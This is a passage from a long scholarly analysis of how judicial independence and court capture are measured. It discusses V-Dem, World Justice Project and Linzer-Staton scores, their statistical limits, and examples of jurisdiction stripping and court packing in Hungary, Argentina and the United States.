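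The scores being compared have to come from the same release. V-Dem recalculates the whole dataset every year as it adds experts, and Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Democracy Report 2026* that this corrects scores in earlier reports. Comparing a score in the new release with one in an old report therefore mixes changes in the country with changes in the estimates.

### What fell in the United States

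The American drop was the largest of any country that year, about three times the next largest. Of the 25,464 yearly scores on the index since 1789, only 36 fell further from the year before. The largest fall was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940.

Nord and colleagues write that American democracy is being dismantled at a speed without precedent in modern history, and they no longer class the country as a liberal democracy. Their report carries a disclaimer that these are not the official views of the V-Dem project. The project's steering committee issued a drier statement that gives the uncertainty ranges. It also calls the declines in the country's scores by far the largest in American history, and places the current level in the range of scores from the 1960s and 1970s.

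The steering committee's examples of the largest falls are oversight of the executive by bodies other than the legislature, investigations by the legislature, censorship of the media, and academic and cultural freedom, none of which is a judicial item. V-Dem's formula gives a rough figure for the courts. The index equals 0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL, where E is the electoral score raised to the power 1.585 and L is the "liberal component". The published scores imply an L of about 0.89 for 2024 and 0.74 for 2025.

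L is the average of three scores: legislative constraints, judicial constraints, and equality before the law with individual liberty. L fell by about 0.15, so the sum of the three fell by about 0.45. Nord and colleagues report that legislative constraints lost a third of their value. The three scores averaged 0.89 before the fall and no score can exceed 1, so legislative constraints must have started at 0.67 or higher and lost at least 0.22. That leaves a combined fall of at most about 0.23 for the other two. Part of that was in equality before the law, which fell to its lowest level in 60 years. A fall of around 0.1 in judicial constraints seems a reasonable guess, although rounding in the published scores could move it by several hundredths.

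So the most dramatic fall in the 2026 release contains only a modest amount of information about American courts, and less about the Supreme Court, which accounts for two of the five judicial items. The 0.57 is weak evidence that the Supreme Court was captured, because it mostly reflects Congress, the media and the universities.

### Have the experts become stricter?

V-Dem's model corrects for an expert who is stricter than others, but not for all of them becoming stricter at once. In the example above, the lenient expert had a threshold of 0 and the court a z of 0.5. Suppose the court doesn't change, but the news makes every expert gloomier and their thresholds move from 0 to 0.8. The chance of "seldom" or "never" falls from 69% to 38%. A model that assumes the old threshold will lower its estimate of z from 0.5 to −0.3. The published range won't show this error, because the experts still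 agree with one another.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng used indicators that need little judgment, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little sign of a global democratic decline over the preceding decade, although indices that depend on experts were falling. They considered whether experts had become more pessimistic or leaders had moved to subtler methods that simple counts don't register. A group of V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the countable indicators cover only part of what democracy means and also involve contestable choices, and they doubted that changes in experts' standards explained the decline in the indices.

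To check for bias, V-Dem surveys its experts about their age, sex, education, employment and views on democracy. Coppedge and colleagues found only one trait consistently linked to the ratings: experts are harsher on their own country. This harshness affects the level of a score much more than its change from one year to the next. Since the 2023 release, an algorithm has also checked for implausible ratings, including sudden jumps across all of an expert's recent scores. After this screening, V-Dem typically examines fewer than 1% of active experts, and it has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen people in ten years.

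These checks are better at catching a careless expert than an opinion the experts share. The screening compares each expert with colleagues and with that expert's own past ratings, so if all five experts' ratings jump together, it looks like a real change in the country. Testing which traits go with harsher ratings also wouldn't reveal an opinion that nearly all of a country's experts hold. This is a particular concern for the United States. Most of the experts who rate it should be Americans and most are academics, so a critic can say that American academics were never likely to rate this president generously. The experts' names are secret for good reasons, but the secrecy makes it impossible to answer the critic by pointing to who is on the panel.

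The vignettes could help here because they describe invented courts, which stay the same from year to year. If experts as a group rated the same description lower in 2026 than in 2020, their standards must have changed. The test is limited because completing the vignettes is optional, and an expert might stay calm about an imaginary country but not about their own.

Another check is to ask different people. The World Justice Project, based in Washington, compiles a yearly rule of law index from its own surveys of lawyers, other experts and households. Its 2025 edition lowered the United States' score by 2.8% and ranked it 27th, with the largest falls in constraints on the executive and fundamental rights, according to Interia's *Nowy światowy ranking, zmiana pozycji Polski*. That was the biggest decline in its group of EU, European Free Trade Association and North American countries. In the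 2026 edition the country ranked 30th, as The Indian Express' *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026) reported. The 2.8% fall is far smaller than V-Dem's 24%, but the World Justice Project's index also covers matters such as crime, which a president's conduct barely affects. Since both indices fell, the decline is unlikely to reflect only the pessimism of five or so professors, though the agreement is much weaker evidence of its size.

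The case for countable indicators is weaker for courts than for elections. A count of defeated incumbents provides some information about elections, but the nearest equivalent for courts, Feld and Voigt's de facto index, can't distinguish an obedient court from an independent one. Expert judgment is needed to notice a court that has become obedient without incident, though that judgment can drift over time.

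When the rating for high court independence falls sharply, an observer should look for dated events that could have caused the fall, such as a dismissal, a new appointment rule or a run of surprising judgments. If there are several, the experts were probably responding to them. The rating then adds less evidence than it seems to, because an observer who has already counted those events would be counting them twice. If there are none, the experts' mood may have changed, or they may know something that newspapers haven't reported. The observer can at least check the individual ratings to see whether all five moved or only two.

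### Surveys of lawyers, companies and the public

Several other yearly publications cover courts. Bianet's *Turkey ranks 117th out of 143 countries in 2026 rule of law* (2026) describes the World Justice Project's latest index. The European Commission's EU Justice Scoreboard compares the justice systems of the member states. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the Global State of Democracy Indices.

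| Product | Who answers | What it covers | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | About five experts per country and survey | Separate items on the high court, other courts, compliance, purges and packing | March, for the previous year |
| World Justice Project index | 215,000 households and 3,400 lawyers and other experts in 143 countries | Eight categories with 44 sub-factors, from corruption and crime to civil and criminal justice | October |
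| EU Justice Scoreboard | Samples of the public and of companies in each member state; national authorities supply statistics | How independent people think courts and judges are; also length of proceedings, resources and rules protecting judges | Yearly, usually between late spring and midsummer |
| International IDEA's indices | Nobody directly, since they mostly combine other organisations' data | Many aspects of democracy, including the rule of law | Yearly |

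International IDEA's measure is the least independent of the four. According to its *Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2025), a team of its staff and two outside experts builds the indices from existing indicators. The *GSoD Indices Codebook v10* (2026) lists V-Dem's 2026 release and Freedom House's ratings among the datasets. If V-Dem's experts lower a country's judicial scores, International IDEA's figures are therefore likely to fall too. If a fall in V-Dem's rating has a likelihood ratio of 4, an observer who multiplied by another 4 for the fall in International IDEA's index would get 16 by counting the same five opinions twice.

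The EU Justice Scoreboard measures perceptions most directly. Pollsters ask people to rate the independence of their country's courts and judges from very good to very bad, and ask those who give a bad rating for the reason, such as pressure from the government and politicians. The ratings are useful because people who distrust the courts may stop using them, but the ratings are much weaker as evidence of capture. Most respondents have never been in a courtroom and know about judges from the media, so a government can lower the score by attacking honest judges every week, or raise it through television stations it owns. Company managers have more experience of courts, but mostly in contract and tax cases, which a captured judiciary often handles properly.

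The World Justice Project surveys about 1,500 households and 24 experts per country, with more than 40 lawyers for Poland in 2025, according to Interia. That is a larger expert panel than V-Dem's five, but the lawyers know legal practice in general, and few of them will have followed a constitutional court closely. The 2026 index includes sub-factors on whether the judiciary limits the government's power and whether the government improperly influences civil and criminal justice. The first of these declined in 63% of countries, according to Apsny.ge's *Грузия ухудшила свои позиции в Индексе верховенства права WJP* (2026). For questions about courts, these sub-factors are more useful than the overall score or the ranking. Turkey rose one place in the 2026 ranking even though its score fell, because other countries did worse.

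### Poland's rise

Poland's overall score in the World Justice Project's index has risen by 4.22% since 2023, the largest three-year improvement of any country. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska liderem odnowy. Wskaźnik Praworządności WJP 2026* (2026) reports that the organisation attributes the rise to the revival of democratic checks and institutional safeguards. Poland ranks 32nd of 143 countries.

In those same three years the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent tribunal, the government left dozens of the Tribunal's rulings unpublished, and two people claimed to be in charge of it. These events are consistent with the index, where a score of 0.66 in 2025 and a rise of just under 1% in 2026 imply a gain of less than 0.03 since 2023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The index has 44 sub-factors, so moving one from the worst possible value to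 the best would change the overall score by only about 0.02. Even if the Tribunal became perfectly independent or collapsed completely, the effect on Poland's total would be hard to distinguish from the effect of better policing.

A country's score can also improve in a given year for reasons other than its courts. In the 2025 edition, Poland's marks for absence of corruption and for security improved, while its mark for the effectiveness of its justice system fell. Its lowest mark was 0.3, for the speed of civil justice. Slow courts are a serious problem for people waiting for a judgment, but courts can be slow without government interference.

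Even the most relevant sub-factor averages over courts in different situations. A Polish lawyer asked whether the judiciary limits the government has to give one answer for the Tribunal, the disputed chambers of the Supreme Court, the administrative courts and thousands of ordinary judges. A rise in the score may mean that pressure on ordinary judges has eased since the change of government, which would be good news for someone suing a ministry in a regional court. But it would not help the civil court in the crossword case, which had to decide whether one particular chamber was a court at all.

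## Combining several ratings into one estimate

Several research teams have rated the same courts over the same decades, and their errors only partly overlap, so combining their ratings should give a better estimate than any one of them alone. The best-known attempt is the measure by Linzer and Staton, which gives 200 countries a score between 0 and 1 for each year from 1948 to 2012. The score describes a country's judiciary as a whole, so it doesn't rate a constitutional court separately. It also covers only pressure from outside the judiciary, which leaves out pressure from senior judges who punish their critics, as in Slovakia.

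### Eight indicators with many gaps

The table lists the measure's eight indicators. The last column gives the model's estimate of each indicator's discrimination. Indicators with higher discrimination move the score more.

| Indicator | What it covers | Years | Missing | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive constraints (Polity IV) | Limits on the executive's discretion | 1948–2010 | 14% | 12.2 |
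| Cingranelli-Richards | Judicial independence, mixing rules and practice | 1981–2009 | 48% | 6.5 |
| Keith | Judicial independence in practice | 1980–2010 | 44% | 6.2 |
| Howard-Carey | Judges' autonomy, including due process for the accused | 1992–1999 | 86% | 5.1 |
| Contract-intensive money | Share of the money supply held in banks | 1948–2008 | 27% | 4.6 |
| Law and order (PRS Group) | The legal system and how far people obey the law | 1984–2008 | 67% | 3.8 |
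| Global Competitiveness Report | Judicial independence, without a clear definition | 1995, 2000–2005 | 94% | 3.1 |
| Feld-Voigt de facto index | Events affecting the highest court | 1980–2003 | 81% | 3.0 |

Three of these indicators are indirect: executive constraints, law and order, and money. Linzer and Staton include the money indicator because people are more likely to use banks if they trust the institutions that protect property, and courts are central among those.

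Eight complete indicators would supply 78,520 ratings for the 9,815 combinations of country and year. Only 33,354 exist, so 58% are missing, and each country has an average of 3.4 ratings per year. Before 1980 only two indicators exist, executive constraints and money, and neither was designed to measure courts. The gaps are worst in poorer countries, where the research teams disagree most.

Linzer and Staton use each country's single Feld-Voigt score for every year from 1980 to 2003, and they call the starting date arbitrary. A constant score can't show a change in a court, and it slightly dampens any change the other indicators show.

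### From a level of independence to a rating

The model resembles V-Dem's, but it combines whole datasets where V-Dem combines individual experts. Linzer and Staton first divide every indicator into between three and eight ordered categories. The probability that indicator r places country k in category m in year t is then

Pr(yᵣₖₜ = m) = logit⁻¹[βᵣ(τᵣₘ − xₖₜ)] − logit⁻¹[βᵣ(τᵣ₍ₘ₋₁₎ − xₖₜ)]

The symbols have these meanings:

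- yᵣₖₜ is the rating that indicator r gives country k in year t.
- xₖₜ is the true level of independence, between 0 and 1.
- τᵣₘ is the threshold between category m and the category above it. The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so the outermost thresholds are −∞ and ∞.
- βᵣ is the discrimination of indicator r, which can't be negative. It does the same job as an expert's reliability in V-Dem's model.
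- logit⁻¹(a) stands for 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

The expression before the minus sign is the probability of a rating in category m or lower. Subtracting the probability of a rating below m leaves the probability of a rating in m.

Take an invented indicator with three categories, a discrimination of 10 and thresholds at 0.35 and 0.70. It would rate judiciaries at three different levels as follows:

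| True level x | Lowest category | Middle category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 26% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 18% | 70% | 12% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 18% | 1% |

With a discrimination of 3 instead of 10, a judiciary at 0.80 would have a 21% chance of the lowest rating, so that rating would be weak evidence of trouble.

The thresholds also make different scales comparable. A country whose people keep 70% of its money in banks scores 0.7 out of 1 on that indicator. Most countries score high on it, and a 0.7 goes with low judicial independence. A simple average of the eight indicators would count the 0.7 as a fairly high score.

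Executive constraints has almost twice the discrimination of any other indicator. This means that it agrees closely with what the indicators have in common, but not that it measures judicial independence accurately. Cuba's estimate rises slightly after 2005 because its rating for executive constraints went from 1 to 3. The raters judged that Raúl Castro had less control over the Politburo than Fidel had, which is not directly about judges. Linzer and Staton defend the rise, arguing that a less dominant leader can leave courts more room, and they note that the estimate also becomes more uncertain. The opposite error matters more for detecting capture. A government that takes over the courts but still faces a strong legislature could keep a good rating on the most influential indicator.

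The model also assumes that the indicators' errors are unrelated once the true level of independence is accounted for. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton warn that errors in such measures are correlated. If several teams make the same mistake, the model will treat it as a real feature of the courts.

### From one year to the next

A second equation links each year's level to the level of the year before:

xₖₜ ~ N(xₖ₍ₜ₋₁₎, σₖ²) I(0, 1)

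The level follows a random walk, in which each year's value is drawn from a bell curve, N, centred on the previous year's value, and I(0, 1) keeps the value between 0 and 1. Each country k has its own variance, σₖ², whose square root, σₖ, is the country's yearly standard deviation. When the level is far from both 0 and 1, it changes by less than σₖ in about two years out of three. Linzer and Staton initially treat every value of σₖ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and the model estimates σₖ from the country's own record.

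The link between years lets the model fill gaps. If a country has ratings for 1960 to 1970 and from 1975 onwards, the model infers the missing years from the levels on both sides. The link also filters out noise. In Venezuela, a plain average of the available indicators drops sharply in 1980 and 2009, recovering the following year each time. The model instead shows a gradual decline under Hugo Chávez, whose government packed courts and purged judges.

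Because the scale runs only from 0 to 1, judiciaries that stay near either end get the narrowest uncertainty ranges. Linzer and Staton regard this as an advantage, since raters find the cases in the middle hardest to judge, while models without limits are least certain about the extremes. But a narrow range around a long-independent judiciary partly reflects the assumption that it will stay independent.

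### How well the model fits

Linzer and Staton tested the model by using it to simulate ratings and comparing these with the real ones. The eight indicators have 42 possible ratings between them, and for 41 of these the real frequency lay within the range that covered 95% of the simulations. This is a good result, as about two should fall outside by chance. But the test covers only how common each rating is overall, so a model could pass it and still misdate a particular country's decline.

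Linzer and Staton also re-estimated the model without the Feld-Voigt index, and the new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.99 across all countries and years. Without the money indicator, the correlation was 0.97. These correlations mainly reflect lasting differences between countries, so they don't establish that the model measures changes within a country reliably. Suppose 90% of the variation in true independence is between countries. A measure that gave each country its long-run average every year would never show a change, yet it would correlate with the truth at about 0.95 (the square root of 0.9).

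The correlations within single countries matter more for detecting capture. They exceed 0.95 in 85% of countries without the Feld-Voigt index, but only in "more than half" without the money indicator. The estimated path of judicial independence in many countries therefore depends noticeably on how much cash people hold.

The estimates fit well-known episodes. Spain's score jumps after Franco's death, and Argentina's falls abruptly at the end of the 1980s, when the president began to pack the Supreme Court. Chile's score is low under Pinochet, although the political scientist Lisa Hilbink argues that the Chilean judiciary remained independent then. Linzer and Staton also cite studies in which the measure predicts outcomes that theory links to judicial independence. In one of them, parties accept election results more readily where courts are more independent. This finding supports the measure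 less than it seems to, because the measure relies heavily on an indicator of limits on the executive, and those limits may themselves make parties readier to accept defeat.

### A stable court is the hardest to see falling

Suppose, as an illustration, that a judiciary's estimate was 0.80 last year. This year it has just one new rating, from the invented three-category indicator above, and the rating is the lowest possible. The most probable new level x then satisfies

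x = 0.80 − βσ²(1 − p)

where p is the probability that a judiciary at level x gets the lowest rating. The result depends heavily on the yearly standard deviation σ:

- If σ is 0.05, βσ² is 10 × 0.0025, or 0.025. The value of p is about 0.01, and the estimate falls to about 0.775.
- If σ is 0.20, βσ² is 10 × 0.04, or 0.4. The value of p is about 0.21, and the estimate falls to about 0.48.

A bad rating barely changes the estimate for a country with a calm history, but the same rating looks like a collapse in a country with a turbulent one. This is partly reasonable, because a single bad rating after sixty good years is probably a mistake. But those sixty years are weak evidence of what happens once a government sets out to take over the courts.

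Additional bad ratings can lower the estimate only by a limited amount. Since 1 − p can't exceed 1, a single rating can lower the most probable value by at most βσ², where β is the indicator's discrimination. The discriminations of the eight real indicators add up to about 44.6. If σ is 0.05, the worst possible ratings from all eight in the same year would lower the estimate by at most 44.6 × 0.0025, or 0.11, leaving the judiciary's score at about 0.69 or higher.

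This calculation keeps σ fixed, whereas the full model would raise its estimate of σ after a large fall. The effect is limited because σ reflects the country's whole history. If a country's score moved by 0.05 in each of 63 years and by 0.50 in one, its typical yearly change (the square root of the average squared change) would be only about 0.08. Even with σ at 0.08, eight worst-possible ratings in one year would lower the estimate by less than 0.3.

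Linzer and Staton suggest that researchers who know of a sudden break, such as a transition from dictatorship to democracy, could split the country's series there and estimate the two parts separately. This is useful to historians, but someone trying to find out whether a break has happened doesn't yet know where to split.

### Allowing for sudden jumps

Models that treat every year separately waste information, while models that link the years give biased results when the true level changes quickly. Reuning, Kenwick and Fariss (2019), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Latent Variable Models*, describe this trade-off and propose a "robust" model that can reduce the bias. It assumes that yearly changes follow a distribution with heavier tails than the bell curve, so most changes are still small, but a very large one is no longer almost impossible.

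One such distribution is Student's t with four degrees of freedom. If it replaces the bell curve in the example, with a scale of 0.05, a single lowest rating lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.78, about as little as before. But if three such indicators all give the lowest rating in the same year, the estimate drops to about 0.27, compared with 0.73 under the bell curve with a σ of 0.05. With heavier tails, an isolated bad rating therefore has little effect, but the estimate still falls sharply when several indicators agree. This also raises the risk of a false alarm if those indicators share the same error.

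Reuning and colleagues' robust model outperformed the other models in simulations with rapid changes and did as well as the standard linked model in simulations without them. With real data, it gave more precise estimates of sudden events, such as martial law in the Philippines from 1972, and detected shocks in judges' voting patterns that the standard model had missed.

Binding (2025), in *Adding regularized horseshoes to the dynamics of latent variable models*, tested a distribution that makes it more likely that nothing changes, while still allowing large jumps. On a set of democracy ratings, it predicted 62.9% of the ratings correctly, compared with 61.7% for Student's t and 58.5% for the bell curve. Its uncertainty ranges were, on average, less than half as wide as the bell curve's. All these comparisons use complete series, with data from both before and after each jump.

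### Why the latest year is the least certain

In a complete series, ratings from later years help to estimate independence in earlier years. The newest year has no later ratings, so its estimate is the most likely to change.

In the example with a σ of 0.20, the first year's estimate was 0.48 after one lowest rating. If the next year's rating is also the lowest, the model lowers the first year's estimate to 0.41. If it is the highest, the model raises that estimate to 0.59, because the bad rating now looks more like a mistake. Nobody can know in the first year which of these numbers will end up in the published series.

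With a σ of 0.05, the estimate reaches 0.48 only after the court gets the lowest rating five years in a row. By then the model has lowered its estimate for the first of those years from 0.775 to 0.69. A graph drawn in the fifth year therefore shows a decline well under way in the first, although someone who ran the model in the first year would have seen a drop of only 0.025. Smooth historical curves can make a takeover look much easier to detect at the time than it was.

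The uncertainty for a missing year also depends on whether there are ratings both before and after it. Suppose σ is 0.05 and a judiciary's level is known exactly for 1970 and 1975. Without ratings for 1972, the standard deviation for that year is about 0.055. If the data stop in 1970 instead, the standard deviation is 0.07 for 1972 and 0.10 for 1974, and it keeps growing.

This problem affects similar models in other fields. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (Wang, Berger and Burdick, 2013) estimates pupils' changing reading ability with a model that researchers can run either on all the data afterwards or "on-line", for real-time predictions. Linzer and Staton ran their model on all the data afterwards. To find out how well their model works as a warning system, a researcher would have to re-run it for each past year using only the ratings that existed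 then, and count the false alarms and misses.

Linzer and Staton's own series is particularly weak at the end. Only executive constraints and Keith's rating extend to 2010, and no indicator goes further. The scores for 2011 and 2012 therefore add no new evidence and mostly carry the 2010 level forward with more uncertainty. When the article appeared in 2015, the year the takeover of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal began, its newest evidence was already five years old.

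### Later versions and Epperly's tests

Researchers have since updated the measure, and Hayo and Voigt's 2019 dataset on the long-term relationship between rules and practice uses an updated version. One update adds two V-Dem items, high court independence and compliance with the high court. These items are more recent and concern courts directly, but including them means that a fall in the combined score and a fall in V-Dem's rating are no longer separate signs. The same is true of International IDEA's indices.

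*Measures of De Facto Judicial Independence*, by the political scientist Epperly, tests the validity of the Linzer-Staton and V-Dem measures. It examines whether their content matches the concept, whether they relate to other variables as theory predicts, and whether their results look right to someone who knows the history. Epperly used the historical record as a benchmark, including the worldwide expansion of judicial power since the mid-twentieth century. His statistical analyses and case studies showed strengths in both measures but also significant problems. He concluded that researchers need to be careful with them both when comparing countries and when following one country over time.

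Epperly's warning about single countries matters most for detecting capture. A measure can follow a worldwide trend over fifty years and still misdate one government's takeover of one court by several years, or miss it altogether. Epperly also thinks the problems with V-Dem's ratings are serious enough to affect the updated combined measure. For this reason, Epperly and Zeng (2024), in *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance*, used only the original eight indicators to study why governments tolerate independent courts. That choice avoids those problems but leaves out the recent years, which an observer needs most.

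An observer could also re-estimate the model with current ratings, because Linzer and Staton have published the materials for reproducing their results. The observer would first need to check the variance of the starting assumption for the discriminations. Their article gives it as 0.1, which would make values between 3 and 12 extremely unlikely in advance. The software they used, JAGS, defines a bell curve by the inverse of its variance, so the intended variance may have been 10.

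Even with better data, a single score would be limited because independence can differ between types of case. *Multidimensional Judicial Independence* (Bodnaruk 2016) addresses this with a latent variable model that separates social, economic and political cases. Such a model needs indicators that distinguish between types of case, and most of the eight above don't.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

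A researcher can easily treat a downloaded score of 0.60 as exact and forget its range. Crabtree and Fariss (2015), in *Uncovering patterns among latent variables*, re-examined the relationship between judicial independence and governments' respect for human rights using latent measures of both, and demonstrated a simple way to include the uncertainty of those measures in the analysis.

Researchers usually account for uncertainty in the scores by using the simulations behind them. Each simulation produces one possible history of every country's courts. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on many of these histories and combines the results, so the final range reflects how much the answer varies between them. An analysis that uses only the average scores ignores this variation and usually looks more certain than it should.

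As with V-Dem's scores, the simulations can show whether a single country's decline is real. Suppose a judiciary scored 0.60 last year and 0.52 this year, each with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the errors of the two scores were unrelated, there would be a 24% chance that the judiciary hadn't declined. But the model links neighbouring years, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance is only about 1%. An observer can estimate this chance without guessing the correlation by counting the share of simulated histories in which the score doesn't fall.

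The simulations also give the probability that a judiciary is below a given level. No point on the scale marks the beginning of capture, but an observer might decide to stop relying on courts that score below 0.30. Linzer and Staton's graphs show ranges with an 80% probability of containing the true level. If a judiciary scores 0.38 with a range from 0.25 to 0.51, the standard deviation is about 0.10, and the chance that the true level is below 0.30 is about 21%. Treating the judiciary as below 0.30 would then be justified only if a miss did almost four times as much harm as a false alarm.

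## Watching for changes that bring a court under control

A government that wants control of a court usually has to change the court's powers, members, procedures or funding, and it makes most of these changes through published laws, decrees and appointments. But governments also make these kinds of changes for ordinary reasons, which makes attempts at control harder to identify.

In *Unchecking Power and Capturing Courts*, Satterthwaite, Sydow and Polk distinguish measures that increase a government's control over judges from measures that reduce what courts can do. Satterthwaite is the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. A government may also use existing procedures, such as prosecution or discipline, against individual judges, and in extreme cases it detains or kills them.

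A court that has lost some of its powers hasn't been captured if it still decides its remaining cases independently, though a litigant whose case no judge may hear is no better off than one before a captured court. According to Petrov's *(De)Judicialization of Politics in the Era of Populism*, populist governments that go after a constitutional court may stop it from reviewing laws, skew it in their favour, or in the long run turn it into a sham whose position changes with their wishes.

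### Jurisdiction stripping

A legislature can strip a court of jurisdiction by removing a subject or a remedy from its powers, restricting who may sue, or moving cases to a new court.

The best-known example of a legislature taking a subject away from a court is American. In 1867 the army arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, over articles attacking the military government Congress had imposed on the defeated South. He asked a federal court to release him, lost, and appealed to the Supreme Court under a statute Congress had passed earlier in 1867. The Court heard his case in March 1868. Many in Congress feared it would declare military rule unconstitutional, so on 27 March, before the Court had decided, Congress overrode the president's veto and repealed the provision that allowed his appeal. The Court dismissed the case in *Ex parte McCardle* (1869). The US Constitution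 lets Congress make exceptions to the Court's jurisdiction over appeals, and Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that the justices were "not at liberty to inquire into the motives of the legislature".

The Court remained independent after 1868, although an observer that year would have had good reason to predict capture, since a partisan majority in Congress had removed a pending case to avoid a ruling it feared. Chase pointed out that the repeal had closed only one route to the Court, and later in 1869 the justices agreed to hear another army prisoner's case by a different route. In 1872, in *United States v. Klein*, they refused to apply a statute that in effect told them how to decide claims by pardoned Confederates. But Congress did get what it wanted in McCardle's case, because the Court never ruled on military government in the South.

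On 26 October 2010, Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments to public employees. The governing party, Fidesz, proposed a constitutional amendment the same day, and parliament passed it on 16 November. From then on, the Court could review laws on the budget and central taxes only for violations of a few rights, including life and human dignity, the protection of personal data, and freedom of conscience and religion. It could no longer strike down a tax for violating property rights or equality. An observer could have seen the connection within a day by reading the judgment and the bill.

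Hungary's constitution, which took effect in 2012, keeps the limit on the Constitutional Court's review of budget and tax laws for as long as public debt exceeds half of GDP. Rohac (2021) pointed out in testimony to the US Helsinki Commission that Hungary's debt has been above that level since 1989, so the limit is less temporary than the condition makes it look. He describes this review as disabled, which is slightly too strong, because in May 2011 the Court used the right to human dignity to strike down part of a re-enacted severance tax.

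A legislature can have innocent reasons for removing a subject from a court, since it has to decide which court hears what. In 1988 Congress abolished most of the appeals that the US Supreme Court had to hear, and the justices supported the change because they wanted to choose their own cases. Lower courts still decided those disputes. In Hungary, no court besides the Constitutional Court could strike down a tax law. The useful test is therefore whether some independent court can still hear the claim.

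When a legislature removes a remedy, judges can still hear a case and rule against the government, but they can do little about it. On 9 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the No Rogue Rulings Act, which would have stopped most district judges from issuing orders that protect anyone other than the parties to the case. Under the bill, if a policy affected 10,000 people and 200 of them sued and won, the government could have kept applying it to the other 9,800.

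In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred federal courts from punishing anyone for disobeying an injunction unless the judge had required a financial guarantee from the party who requested the injunction. Judges often require none from people who sue the government. The clause covered injunctions already issued, so it would have made many of those against the government unenforceable. It was dropped in the Senate.

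Limiting nationwide orders can be reasonably defended. Administrations of both parties have complained that a single district judge can stop a national policy, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that such orders probably exceed the powers Congress has given federal judges. It left class actions open as a way to protect larger groups. It is much harder to find an innocent reason for the contempt clause, which would have let officials ignore even sound orders and did nothing to narrow bad ones.

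Restricting standing, the right to bring a case, leaves a court's powers intact but keeps cases from reaching it. Until 2012 anyone could ask Hungary's Constitutional Court to review a law, whether or not it affected them. The new rules reserved general challenges for a few office-holders and groups, mostly under government control according to Rohac. One of these groups was a quarter of the members of parliament, which meant 97 of the 386 members elected in 2010. The Socialists had 59 seats, the far-right Jobbik 47 and the green party LMP 16, so the opposition could bring a challenge only if the Socialists and Jobbik acted together.

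Many European constitutional courts, however, refuse challenges from people whom a law doesn't affect, and Hungary also gave those who are affected a new right to complain. An observer should check whether anyone outside the government can still, in practice, bring the cases the government would most like to avoid.

Moving cases to a new court lets a government appoint all of its first judges at once. In December 2018 Hungary's parliament passed laws creating separate administrative courts to hear disputes with the state, with the justice minister having a large say in appointments. The government shelved the plan in 2019 after criticism from abroad. Specialised administrative courts are normal, and Germany has had them for generations, so the existence of a new court matters less than who is appointed to it and whether the old court's judges move with the cases. The purpose was clearer in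 Czechoslovakia in 1948, when the Communists set up a State Court for show trials of their opponents.

Graver (2024), in *On judges when the rule of law is under attack*, sees restricting jurisdiction as typical of earlier dictatorships and not prominent today, because modern autocrats prefer to keep constitutional review and control the judges who carry it out. Hungary's government both restricted jurisdiction and took control of the judges. Stripping a court of jurisdiction suggests that the government doesn't yet trust the court to rule the way it wants, so on its own this is better evidence of an attack than of a completed capture.

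### Court packing

Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, define packing as a change in an existing court's composition that is irregular, that somebody actively brings about, and that creates a new majority or restricts the old one. "Irregular" means contrary to established constitutional norms, including unwritten conventions. Under this definition, a president who fills the seat of a judge who retired voluntarily hasn't packed the court, even if the majority changes. They sort the methods into three strategies:

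| Strategy | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding | Adding seats | Argentina went from 5 to 9 Supreme Court judges in 1990 |
| Emptying | Cutting seats, blocking appointments, sending judges on forced leave, keeping them off cases | Argentina's military government cut the court from 7 judges to 5 in 1966 |
| Swapping | Lowering the retirement age, shortening terms, vetting, abusive discipline, impeachment or prosecution, forced resignation, generous offers to retire, appointing early to seats that aren't yet vacant, violence | Bangladesh lowered the judges' retirement age from 65 to 62 in 1977, which removed several at once |

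A government can gain a majority on a court by adding a few seats. If a court has n judges and k of them already side with the government, adding a seats produces a friendly majority when a is greater than n − 2k. President Carlos Menem of Argentina had one friendly judge out of five, so he needed four new seats, and he created four. Argentines came to call the result the "automatic majority". Hungary expanded its Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, which would give the government a majority only if at least four of the existing judges were friendly. Kosař and Šipulová note that the Hungarian government took several years to gain full control.

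Packing can also work without a majority. Suppose a government has 4 friendly judges out of 13 and adds two seats, which gives it 6 of 15. Those six can't win a vote on their own, but if the court needs two-thirds, or 10 votes, to strike down a law, they can block every such ruling. In courts that sit in panels, a government may need only the panel that hears elections or discipline. Hugo Chávez raised the number of judges on Venezuela's Supreme Court from 20 to 32 in a way that gave him a majority in every panel.

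New seats are among the easiest signs to put a date on, because a bill has to state the number. Such bills may also appear years before one passes. A bill to expand Arizona's Supreme Court from five judges to seven failed in 2011 and again in 2015, then became law in May 2016. Versteeg recounts that Georgia's legislature first considered adding two judges in 2006 and added them in 2016. In both states, Republicans said that growing populations needed larger courts, and Democrats accused them of court packing.

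Workload is a common and often genuine reason for adding judges. The Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew from 13 judges in 2003 to 33 in 2020, under several presidents and justice ministers, and each increase required the consent of its chief justice. In Arizona, the chief justice objected to the expansion. An observer can also compare the number of new cases per judge before the bill with earlier years. Workload is a weak explanation if the caseload is flat and the court opposes adding judges.

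Emptying a court is less visible because it often requires no action. The Czech president Václav Klaus declined to nominate constitutional judges, and the court could barely function between 2003 and 2005. The dates when judges' terms end are public, so an observer can list expected vacancies in advance and note each seat that stays empty. Parliaments often leave seats empty simply because no candidate has enough votes, so a vacancy is a stronger warning sign when a candidate has been validly chosen and a single office-holder blocks the appointment.

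### Lower retirement ages

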